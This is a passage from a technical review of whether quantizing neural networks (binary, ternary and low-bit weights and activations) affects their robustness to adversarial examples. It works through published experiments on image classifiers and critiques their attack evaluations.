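The results of adversarial training with FGSM examples are another reason to distrust the plain binary network's 78% accuracy. Over the last five of fifteen epochs, this training raised accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3 from 17% to 70% for the full-precision network and from 16% to 41% for the scaled binary network, but lowered it from 78% to 58% for the plain binary network. Galloway and colleagues suggest that the real-valued weights behind the binary ones had settled near their final values by the time adversarial training began, so few binary weights could still change sign.

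Training with PGD for the last five epochs worked better. With 256 filters, the scaled binary network kept 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at budget 0.3 and the full-precision network kept 85%, a difference within the margin of error. With 64 filters, the binary network kept 67% and the full-precision network 80.2%. The binary network caught up only when it was wide, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs capacity. Against transferred examples, the PGD-trained networks with 256 filters kept 96.4% and 96.7%.

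Equal robustness with a fraction of the memory is a useful result, and these tables support it better than they support the rest of the case. But it is a weaker claim than saying binarization adds robustness, and FGSM is an easy test for a network trained against PGD.

On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues ran only the transfer attack, with a budget of 0.3, or about 77 on the 0–255 scale, nearly ten times the usual 8. Without adversarial training, the full-precision network with 256 filters kept 22% accuracy and the scaled binary one kept 21%. With FGSM-based training, the full-precision network kept 19% and the binary one 27.6%. They interpret this as a slight advantage for binary networks and credit it to regularization. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, so all four networks had lost most of their accuracy.

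### Random weights against a stronger attack

The stochastic networks stand out most under the targeted $L_2$ version of the CW attack. The attack was run on each of the 10,000 test images nine times, once for each wrong label. After 100 iterations, nearly all the full-precision networks had 0% accuracy, and the best had 1.8%.

| | 64 filters | 128 filters | 256 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary, CW | 7% | 12% | 22% |
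| Stochastic, CW | 71% | 57% | 46% |
| Stochastic, clean images | 92% | 95% | 97% |

The inflated logits can't fully account for this. CW works on the logits directly, so a saturated softmax does not stop it, and the stochastic networks have the scalar anyway. Galloway and colleagues attribute the result to the changing weights. Each step of an attack is computed on a slightly different network, so an attack of $n$ steps is in effect run against an ensemble of $n$ networks, and a direction that helped in one step may not help in the next.

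The CW attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so these percentages do not measure accuracy within a budget. An adversarial example always exists, because the attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 3. The remaining accuracy therefore mostly reflects searches that have not yet succeeded, and it should fall as the attack runs longer. After 1,000 iterations, the length that Carlini and Wagner recommend, the 64-filter stochastic network had dropped from 71% to 38%. The plain binary network was at 19%, with or without adversarial training.

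Running the attack for 1,000 iterations took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, so the defense does substantially increase the computation an attacker needs. But that increase depends on the attacker using one random draw per step. An attacker can instead average the gradient over many draws, as later attacks on randomized defenses do.

The transfer attack shows what randomness contributes when the attacker doesn't use the target's gradient. After PGD training, the stochastic network with 256 filters kept 77.9% accuracy under this attack, compared with 96.4% for the scaled binary network without randomness. The stochastic network's error on clean images was only about 3%, too little to explain the gap. Galloway and colleagues conclude that PGD training worked better because it improves the decision boundary, while randomness only confuses the attacker. They also state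 that binarization brought no substantial improvement against single-step attacks.

### Intermediate precisions and ternary weights

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same pattern as the plain binary network for small fully connected networks on MNIST. With each of three activation functions, fewer bits per weight tended to improve accuracy under FGSM, and binary weights did best. Higher-precision networks are more accurate under very weak attacks because they are better at the task to begin with, but beyond a certain attack strength, lower-precision networks are more accurate. The paper explains that lower precision increases the average distance between the test images and the decision boundaries, so the attacker has to change the images more.

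That would be real robustness, but these experiments used FGSM, and a network with a degraded gradient also appears to have distant decision boundaries under that attack. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that fully binarized networks resisted FGSM and BIM but hardly resisted CW, and that quantizing only the weights made little difference. This last result would be expected if rounding the activations, rather than the weights, degrades the gradient.

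The evidence on ternary weights is much thinner. Li, Zhang and Liu (2016), in *Ternary Weight Networks*, proposed them for efficiency and accuracy. Their method replaces the real weights $W$ of a layer with a pattern $T$ of −1, 0 and +1 and a positive scaling factor $\alpha$, chosen to keep the distance small:

$$\min_{\alpha,\, T} \left\| W - \alpha T \right\|_2^2.$$

In practice, weights with absolute values below a threshold become 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.05 become +1, −1, 0 and 0, and the best scaling factor is the average absolute value of the two weights above the threshold, 0.8. A ternary weight fits in two bits, a sixteenth of the usual 32. Li and colleagues, who did not study robustness, report accuracy only slightly below full precision and well above that of comparable binary networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

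Arguments for ternary networks as a defense are mostly extrapolations from binary ones. Ternary networks of this kind have a built-in scaling factor, so they should behave more like the scaled binary network, which had no advantage under FGSM, than like the plain one. Their zeros might also matter, since a weight of 0 removes a pixel's influence on that unit. Networks with two-bit weights, which appear in some of the work on ensembles below, are not a direct substitute for ternary ones because their four levels (−1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1) do not include zero.

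### Activations with learned thresholds

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, quantized only the activations and combined this with adversarial training. They start from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, passes the whole increase in such a unit's output to the next layer. An activation with a few fixed levels can't do that, because its output has a maximum.

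Their fixed quantizer first applies the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It then shifts the result to the range from 0 to 1, rounds it to $n$ bits and stretches it back:

$$y' = \frac{\tanh(x)}{2\max|\tanh(x)|} + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad y_n = \frac{2\,\text{round}\left((2^n - 1)\,y'\right)}{2^n - 1} - 1.$$

With two bits the levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. If the largest tanh value in the layer is close to 1, every input between 0 and about 0.8 gives 0.33 and every input above that gives 1. A perturbation that raises an input from 2 to 5 therefore has no effect, but one that raises it from 0.79 to 0.82 increases the output by 0.67.

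In the dynamic version, called Dynamic Quantized Activation, the network learns the thresholds between levels along with its weights during adversarial training. An $n$-bit activation has $2^n - 1$ thresholds, so a two-bit activation has three. Training is meant to move the thresholds to places where perturbations rarely cross them.

Rakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested it with a budget of 0.031 (8 on the 0–255 scale). The last column gives results for a transfer attack that used a full-precision VGG-16 as its substitute.

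| Activations | Clean images | PGD, 7 steps | FGSM | Transfer from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.59% | 48.70% | 58.16% | – |
| 3 bits, fixed | 84.14% | 63.23% | 73.18% | – |
| 3 bits, learned thresholds | 84.17% | 75.01% | 74.51% | 60.85% |
| 2 bits, fixed | 82.33% | 70.51% | 71.80% | – |
| 2 bits, learned thresholds | 85.76% | 79.83% | 76.37% | 60.46% |
| 1 bit, fixed | 81.43% | 72.40% | 72.90% | – |
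| 1 bit, learned thresholds | 83.16% | 77.62% | 76.09% | 49.18% |

Gaining 31 percentage points of accuracy under PGD while losing less than two points of clean accuracy would be a very large improvement on adversarial training. However, several of the results are hard to reconcile with a gain of that size.

With learned thresholds, PGD did less damage than FGSM at every precision, as Rakin and colleagues note. PGD takes seven steps to FGSM's one, so it should do at least as much damage if the gradients are informative. On MNIST, the one-bit network with learned thresholds had 98.53% accuracy both on clean images and under PGD with a budget of 0.3. The full-precision network, which had the same adversarial training, lost five percentage points.

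The examples transferred from VGG-16 did far more damage than the direct attacks. They cut the two-bit network's accuracy to 60.46% and the one-bit network's to 49.18%, about what the full-precision network kept under direct PGD. If the transfer attack used the same budget, these figures are tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy. Rakin and colleagues attribute the strength of the VGG-16 examples to that network's larger capacity and its full-precision activations. The second reason implies that the quantized network's own gradients are a poor guide for an attacker. Examples from a second substitute, AlexNet, did little harm, leaving accuracy at about 80% to 83%, so a tester who tried only AlexNet would have missed the problem.

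In their CW experiments without adversarial training, the attack succeeded against every network but needed larger perturbations at lower precision. The average $L_2$ distance was 0.12 with full-precision activations, 0.17 with three bits, 0.26 with two and 0.55 with one. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.55 is a change of about 2.5 per value on the 0–255 scale, and 0.12 is about half a unit. Perturbation size is better evidence than a success rate because it measures how much the attacker had to change the image. It still depends on the gradient, since an attack following poor directions will settle for a larger perturbation than it needs.

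CW had a 0% success rate against adversarially trained networks at every precision, including full precision. But PGD with a budget of 8 fooled the same full-precision network on about half the images. Adversarial examples were plentiful and CW did not find them in the time it was given, so its failure on the quantized networks is very weak evidence that they are robust.

ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's output scores, succeeded on 81.75% of images at full precision and on none at one, two or three bits. It changes individual pixels slightly and measures how the scores respond. If no activation crosses a threshold, the scores stay the same and the estimated slope is zero. Rakin and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that quantization stops ZOO from approximating the gradient, but they count the result as further support for the defense. Later tests of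 tanh quantization used attacks that don't need this kind of gradient estimate.

### Ensembles of mixed precision

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) take it as established that low-precision networks are more robust, citing Galloway and colleagues among others, and try to fix their lower accuracy on clean images. The premise was already in dispute, since Lin and colleagues had found in 2019 that ordinary activation quantization makes networks easier to fool, even with FGSM. *EMPIR* combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones of the same architecture, each starting from different random weights, and classifies images by majority vote. An attack that fools only the full-precision network fails if the other two agree on the right answer.

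Low-precision copies need little memory. For ImageNet, one copy used two bits for weights and activations, and the other used four. Together their weights add $(2 + 4)/32$, or about 19%, to the memory of the full-precision network, whereas two more full-precision networks would add 200%.

Sen and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 (about 26 on the 0–255 scale) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran the CW attack, which has no budget, for 50 iterations.

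| Network | Clean images | CW | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full precision | 98.87% | 3.69% | 14.32% | 0.90% | 0.77% | 4.92% |
| MNIST, ensemble | 98.89% | 86.73% | 67.06% | 18.61% | 17.51% | 47.48% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 74.54% | 13.38% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% | 11.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 72.56% | 48.51% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% | 26.78% |
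| ImageNet, full precision | 53.23% | 9.94% | 10.29% | 10.81% | 10.30% | 10.34% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 55.09% | 29.36% | 21.65% | 20.67% | 11.76% | 20.86% |

The main claim is the average gain in the last column, which is 42.6 points on MNIST, 15.2 on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on ImageNet. An average over attacks is a poor measure of robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. Under PGD, the most damaging attack on all three ensembles, the gains over full precision were 16.7, 2.9 and 1.5 points. CW accounts for the largest share of the average gain on every dataset, and it ran for half as long as the shorter of Galloway and colleagues' runs.

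PGD differs from BIM only in starting from a random point within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, with both attacks taking 40 steps of the same length, the ensemble's accuracy was 24.59% under BIM and 13.55% under PGD. On ImageNet, PGD reduced accuracy more in 5 steps than BIM did in 40. The starting point hardly mattered for the full-precision networks. Plausibly, the ensemble's gradient at the original image points in a poor direction for the attack, and a random step away from the image helps the attack find a better one.

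The attacks also depended on how Sen and colleagues defined a gradient for a majority vote, which has none of its own. They averaged the gradients of the networks that voted for the winning class. If the full-precision network and one low-precision copy classify an image as a cat and the other copy classifies it as a dog, the attack averages the gradients of the first two. This is a reasonable choice, but an attacker can combine the networks differently, as later attacks on ensemble defenses did.

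EMPIR also outperformed PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10. However, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD was 8.52%, below the undefended network's 10.69%, so the training had evidently failed. Sen and colleagues had trained this fairly small network with a perturbation budget of up to 0.3, about ten times the usual budget for such images.

Another experiment on MNIST separates the effect of precision from that of voting. Under FGSM, one full-precision network kept 14.32% accuracy and an ensemble of three kept 31%, so voting alone roughly doubled the accuracy. Three low-precision networks kept 56.9%, and the mixed ensemble kept 67.06%. If low precision were the only source of the gain, replacing one low-precision network with a full-precision one should not have helped. The result fits better with the idea that networks of different precisions make different mistakes,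 so one perturbation rarely fools a majority of them.

### Switching precision at random

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) builds on that idea but starts from a view less favourable to the original claim, describing quantized networks as vulnerable to attack unless they have sophisticated protection. Its defense relies on the differences between precisions. The method rounds an adversarially trained network to several precisions after training. The paper reports that adversarial examples made for one precision transfer poorly to the others, although all the versions come from the same weights.

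At inference, the system picks a precision at random, so the attacker does not know which version will process the image. Suppose there are $K$ precisions, and an attack designed for one of them leaves accuracy $a$ when the system happens to use that one and $b$ when it uses another. The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,a + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) b.$$

With five precisions and invented values of $a = 50\%$ and $b = 70\%$, this gives 66%. The gain comes entirely from the gap between $b$ and $a$, so choosing the precision at random would not help if the examples transferred perfectly between precisions.

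*Double-Win Quant* also trains with random precision, to further reduce the transfer of attacks between precisions. It claims much greater robustness and better efficiency than full-precision counterparts, and reports that the advantage holds across attacks, models and datasets. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes a chip design that supports random precision switching on small connected devices with limited resources.

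The argument's weak point is its assumption that the attacker prepares the image for a single precision. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the short list of possible precisions and could average the gradients over all of them to look for one perturbation that fools the network at most precisions. Poor transfer between precisions does not rule this out, because an example made for one precision was not optimized to work on the others. A fair test of the defense would have to include an attack that uses the averaged gradients.

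## The opposite case: rounding inside the network enlarges perturbations

Lin and colleagues found that networks with ordinary activation quantization were easier to fool than their full-precision counterparts, even though rounding activations at every layer might be expected to remove more perturbations than rounding the pixels once. They think a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. By the later layers it is large enough to push many activations into a different bucket, and rounding then makes the difference bigger. They call this growth "error amplification", a term from an earlier paper on cleaning up attacked images.

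### Noise that grows from layer to layer

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tried to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs before classification in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained a denoising network to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel and put it in front of an already trained classifier. The attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. With a perturbation budget of 16, the denoiser reduced the average distance to the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much noise (0.0360), but accuracy with it was 36.7%.

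To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the perturbation had spread at each layer $l$:

$$E_l = \frac{\left\| f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \right\|}{\left\| f_l(x) \right\|},$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the layer's output for the clean image and $f_l(x_p)$ its output for the perturbed one. They averaged this over 30 attacked images. The denoised images began with little noise, but what remained grew layer by layer. At the top it was close to the level for attacked images that had not gone through the denoiser, and far above the level for images with random Gaussian noise. Training the denoiser to match the classifier's logits instead of the pixels raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones.

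So the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size in pixels, as we would expect from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit. Lin and colleagues also found this with a full-precision network on CIFAR-10, which was 91% accurate under random noise of up to 8 per pixel value but 39% accurate under FGSM with the same limit.

Liao and colleagues measured the growth of perturbations in full-precision networks. They did not measure how much rounding adds to that growth, which is what matters for quantization.

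### Accuracy with one to five bits

Lin and colleagues trained VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, and a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They quantized the output of ReLU6, an activation function that turns negative values into 0 and caps positive ones at 6. Then they attacked the whole test set using FGSM with a budget of 8, computing gradients with the straight-through estimator.

With 5-bit activations, clean accuracy was about the same as at full precision, but accuracy under attack was 25.3 points lower for VGG-16 and 9.2 points lower for the Wide ResNet. The table gives the Wide ResNet's results. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, because the networks with the fewest bits also do worse on clean images.

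| Activations | Clean images | FGSM, budget 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 41% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 32% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 15% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 21% |

The 5-bit row is the most worrying for engineers, because a test on clean images would show a loss of only 0.1 points and nobody would suspect a problem. We can learn little from the 1-bit row, since that network misclassified most of the clean images.

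Not every quantized network is this fragile. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* used smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and quantized weights as well as activations. Under FGSM with a budget of about 8, accuracy was 17% to 19% with two to four bits and 12% at full precision. Under BIM, it was 6% to 11% with two to four bits and 7% at full precision. The quantized networks were about as easy to fool as the full-precision versions. The harm from rounding therefore depends on the architecture, the quantizer, or both. Lin and colleagues' experiments also showed variation between networks, with VGG-16 losing nearly three times as much as the Wide ResNet.

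### Distances between clean and attacked activations

To test their explanation, Lin and colleagues took 128 test images, attacked them with budgets from 1 to 8, and recorded the activations $A$ after the first convolutional layer. They measured the normalized distance

$$D(A, A_{\text{adv}}) = \frac{\left\| A - A_{\text{adv}} \right\|_2}{\left\| A \right\|_2}$$

once on the raw activations and once after rounding both sets to 3 bits. At small budgets, rounding reduced the distance. Above a budget of about 3, it increased it.

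They also followed the distance through the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. These are the values that Lin and colleagues plotted for the input of selected layers:

| Input of layer | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
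| 13 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The distance was about 0.06 at the first layer, whose input is the image itself. Two layers of the full-precision network multiplied it almost by ten, so most of the growth comes before rounding has much effect. From layer 7 on, the distance stopped growing in the full-precision network but kept rising with 2, 4 and 6 bits. With 8 bits, it stayed close to the full-precision distance throughout.

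A distance of 1.29 is close to the 1.41 that would separate two activation patterns of equal length with no active units in common. By layer 13, then, the 2-bit network's response to the attacked image barely resembled its response to the clean one.

Lin and colleagues attribute the quantized networks' extra mistakes to the growing distance. In the last few layers, the mistakes might partly cause the distance instead. A network that misclassifies a cat as a dog should have late activations typical of dogs, so if the 2-bit network gets more images wrong, its average distance will be larger for that reason alone. The first-layer measurement avoids this problem because no classification has happened yet.

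### Crossing a bucket edge

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Lin and colleagues' paper, shows how rounding can enlarge a small change. Three bits over the range from 0 to 6 give eight levels, so the step size is $s = 6/7 \approx 0.857$. Suppose the activations are spread evenly over the range and an attack raises each of them by $\delta = 0.1$. An activation changes its rounded value only if it was within 0.1 of the next bucket edge, which is true of $0.1/0.857$, or about 12%, of them. Each of those jumps a full step and the rest don't move. The mean change and the root-mean-square change are

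$$\frac{\delta}{s} \cdot s = \delta = 0.1, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{s} \cdot s^2} = \sqrt{\delta s} \approx 0.29.$$

Without rounding, both would be 0.1. Rounding preserves the average change but concentrates it in a few activations. Lin and colleagues' distance is based on squares, so it counts a few large changes more heavily than many small ones, and here it nearly triples.

This model predicts an increase for every shift $\delta$ smaller than a step $s$, because $\sqrt{\delta s}$ is then larger than $\delta$, and the relative increase is greatest for the smallest shifts. But Lin and colleagues measured a decrease at small budgets.

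The likely reason is that real activations are not spread evenly. ReLU6 turns every negative input into 0, and many of the remaining activations are small. The lowest bucket runs from 0 to 0.43, so an activation that moves from 0.1 to 0.2 still rounds to 0. In an invented example, 90% of the activations lie evenly between 0 and 0.3, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the whole range. A shift of 0.1 can't push any of the first group past 0.43. Only about 1.2% of all activations cross an edge, and the root-mean-square change is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 without rounding. A shift of 0.3 pushes more than half of the first group past 0.43, and the root-mean-square change is about 0.63, more than double the shift. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern, in which rounding helps up to some threshold and hurts beyond it.

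I would still be careful about reading the distance as damage.

A unit in the next layer sums many activations, so the jumps from rounding partly average out. Suppose it sums 100 evenly spread activations, each with a weight of 0.1. Shifting every activation by 0.1 moves the sum by 1.0 without rounding. With rounding, the sum still moves by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 if the activations cross rounding thresholds independently. Rounding therefore nearly triples the distance between the clean and perturbed activations, while the next unit's input changes by about the same amount, plus some noise.

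*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* reports the opposite threshold, with low precision helping only against strong attacks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because that paper quantized weights and measured accuracy, while Lin and colleagues rounded activations and measured a distance at one layer. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) lists both results in its review of earlier work, along with a third finding that robustness does not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits.

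### How much a one-step attack can show

The accuracy figures for each bit width come from FGSM alone, a limitation that *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization* acknowledges. A weak attack can make a quantized network look too robust, but that can't explain these results, because the quantized networks did worse. The 5-bit Wide ResNet's robust accuracy is at most 30.2%.

The full-precision network's figure of 39.3% is doubtful, because the same kind of network had 1% accuracy when Lin and colleagues attacked it using PGD with the same budget. It had almost no robustness for quantization to remove, so the 9-point gap measures how much better a single gradient step works on the 5-bit network, not a difference in robust accuracy. Comparing bit widths under PGD with a budget of 2 would have been much more informative, since the full-precision network kept 56% accuracy under that attack.

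Two other experiments give the claim some support. Lin and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separately trained VGG-16 and transferred them to the Wide ResNets, and the quantized networks again did worse. They also gave a full-precision ResNet-18 and a version with 2-bit ReLU6 activations the same PGD-based adversarial training:

| ResNet-18 | Clean images | PGD | Transfer from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
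| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit ReLU6 activations | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The quantized network is worse in every column, but under PGD the gap is only 1.6 points, whereas two-bit activations lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy under FGSM by 31 points. The quantized network also lost 4.5 points on clean images, so some of its failures under attack are probably mistakes it would make without an attack.

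### Errors in the weights

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, applied the idea of error amplification to rounded weights. They also report reproducing Lin and colleagues' experiments with similar results. For one layer with weights $W$, a rounding error $\Delta W$, an input $x$ and a perturbation $\Delta x$, the output changes by

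$$\delta = W \Delta x + \Delta W\, x + \Delta W\, \Delta x.$$

The first term is the effect of the attack with the original weights, the second is the effect of rounding on the clean input, and the third is their joint effect. For example, suppose a weight of 0.5 rounds to 0.6 and an attack raises its input from 1 to 1.1. The output goes from 0.5 to 0.66, a change of 0.16. The attack accounts for 0.05 of this, rounding for 0.1, and the two together for 0.01.

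Song and colleagues drop the third term because it is small, but it is the only one that makes the quantized layer respond more strongly to the attack than the original layer. The second term is present even without an attack. It can still make a network easier to fool by moving clean images closer to a decision boundary, but it will also cause mistakes on clean images.

The largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch an input vector measures the rounding error independently of any particular input. A factor above 1 means that a layer can amplify the error. In the last layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the factor was over 2. It was below 1 in the earlier layers examined.

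They then rounded the weights of trained networks to 3 bits:

| Network | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.17% → 98.97% | 4.38% → 2.63% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.40% → 42.69% | 97.77% → 33.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.00% → 47.92% | 2.20% → 11.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.27% → 19.84% | 66.80% → 17.90% |

Rounding nearly destroyed the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, though, the loss already appeared on clean images, and PGD lowered accuracy by only two more points. The second term explains this better than amplification of the attack does.

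It also isn't a general property of low-bit weights. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization*, which were trained with the rounding included, kept 88% clean accuracy with weights of one to four bits, compared with 89% at full precision. Song and colleagues report that combining quantization-aware training with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

### Rounding errors and depth

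More recent work measures how rounding errors accumulate with depth when there is no attacker. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, added random noise to every weight matrix and activation, in proportion to its size, and measured the amplification $G$, the change in a network's predictions per unit of noise. For a network with $D$ layers, he derives

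$$G^2 \approx G_0^2 + \kappa s^2 D,$$

where $G_0$ covers the parts that do not depend on depth and $\kappa$ is a constant. In a residual network, where each layer adds its output to its input, $s$ is the scale of what the layer adds. In a plain network $s$ is 1, so once the network is deep, making it four times deeper roughly doubles the amplification. Scaling each layer's contribution by $1/\sqrt{D}$ removes the effect of depth. His measurements on trained plain networks fit the prediction closely, with $G$ growing as $D$ to the power 0.47 or 0.51, against a predicted 0.5.

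We would expect independent random errors to grow this way. But an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, so Tarawneh's law does not limit how fast an adversarial perturbation can grow.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on phones and other small devices, says that rounding errors usually cancel out in normal use but reinforce an adversarial perturbation at each layer until a small change becomes a safety failure. The claim about cancellation is uncertain. Tarawneh looked for cancellation between layers in his networks and did not find it, though he cites other work that found it in pretrained language models. The claim about reinforcement needs a reason why rounding errors would line up with the perturbation. An attacker who knows the quantized network can search for a perturbation that exploits its bucket edges. An attacker who prepares the attack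 on a full-precision copy cannot control which way the values round, so the rounding may weaken the attack as easily as strengthen it.

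## Defensive quantization and control of the Lipschitz constant

Rounding may do harm because a perturbation has already grown by the time it reaches the later layers. Lin and colleagues propose defensive quantization (DQ) to prevent that growth. They quantize the activations as usual and add a penalty to the training loss that discourages each layer from increasing the distance between two inputs. In their first-layer measurements, rounding shrank the perturbation when the budget was below about 3, and they want every layer to stay in that range. They claim that DQ makes a quantized network more robust than its full-precision counterpart.

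### The penalty on each layer

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $k$ for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le k\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

A network applies its layers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_L$ one after another, so their stretching factors multiply:

$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} \text{Lip}(\phi_i).$$

With 28 layers, a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 per layer allows a perturbation to grow about 165-fold. If no layer has a constant above 1, the perturbation cannot grow, and Lin and colleagues call such a network non-expansive. ReLU activations already meet this condition because their slope never exceeds 1, so only the layers with weights still need to be constrained.

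For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the Lipschitz constant in $L_2$ distance is the spectral norm of $W$, which is its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values of 2 and 0.5, and an attacker who knows this will put the whole perturbation into the first coordinate.

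Computing singular values at every training step would take too long. Lin and colleagues instead use the fact that a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1 has only singular values of 1. They penalize the distance from that condition:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \left\| W_l^\top W_l - I \right\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the norm is the sum of squared entries, each layer's term equals, up to a constant,

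$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_i \left(\sigma_i^2 - 1\right)^2,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. A singular value of 2 adds 9 to the sum, and a value of 1.1 adds only 0.04. But a value of 0.5 adds 0.56, although that direction already shrinks perturbations. The penalty is therefore stricter than a non-expansive network requires.

The idea comes from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, named after Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to non-square matrices. After each ordinary training step, they took an extra step, $W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta W W^\top W$, instead of adding the penalty to the loss. This step turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $(1+\beta)\sigma - \beta\sigma^3$, so a value of 1 does not change. With the $\beta$ of 0.0003 that they used on CIFAR-10, a value of 2 becomes 1.9982, so the correction is tiny at each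 step and builds up over training.

### Convolutions and residual sums

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel over the image, so its weights don't form an ordinary matrix. Lin and colleagues follow Cisse and colleagues in reshaping the weights into a matrix, and they apply the penalty to it. A kernel with $c_{in}$ input channels, $c_{out}$ output channels and a width of $k$ becomes a matrix with $c_{out}$ rows and $c_{in}k^2$ columns.

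The reshaped matrix describes the convolution's effect on one patch of the image, but the patches overlap. With a 3×3 kernel, each pixel appears in nine patches, so the convolution can stretch a perturbation by up to $\sqrt{9} = 3$ times the spectral norm of the matrix. For example, a one-channel kernel with nine weights of 1/3 satisfies the penalty, because as a row it has length 1. But if an attacker brightens every pixel by 8, each output away from the border rises by $9 \times 8/3 = 24$.

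Cisse and colleagues derive this factor for one-dimensional convolutions and divide the layer's output by it. Lin and colleagues do not mention the division.

Most of these networks also apply batch normalization after each convolution. Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation, so a channel with a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes five times larger, along with any perturbation in it. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out that, for this reason, Parseval networks do not strictly enforce their Lipschitz constraint. The networks of Lin and colleagues also apply batch normalization between the convolution and the activation.

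Residual networks need a change to the architecture as well. A residual block outputs $x + F(x)$, and if both terms have a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. A 28-layer Wide ResNet has 12 such blocks, which would allow growth by a factor of $2^{12} = 4096$. Cisse and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues after them, replace the sum with a weighted average,

$$\alpha x + (1 - \alpha) F(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

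The network learns the two coefficients. If a training step leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, a projection moves them to the nearest pair that adds up to 1, here 0.6 and 0.4.

The weighted averages seem to matter as much as the orthogonality penalty. Cisse and colleagues attacked Wide ResNets with FGSM on CIFAR-10. At their highest noise level, an ordinary network kept 67.21% accuracy, a network with only the penalty kept 61.38%, and one with both the penalty and the weighted averages kept 69.10%. That noise was about 1/45 as long as the image. The usual budget of 8 is about 1/16 the length of a uniformly mid-grey image, so even their hardest test was mild by comparison. They used only single-step attacks.

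### What the product bound leaves out

The biggest gap in the theory is the quantizer, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two inputs on either side of a bucket edge can be arbitrarily close and still give outputs a full step apart. For example, 1-bit activations over the range 0 to 6 have levels at 0 and 6 and an edge at 3, so inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 are rounded to 0 and 6, and the difference between them grows by a factor of 300.

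What does hold for a quantizer $Q$ with step size $s$ is

$$|Q(a) - Q(b)| \le |a - b| + s,$$

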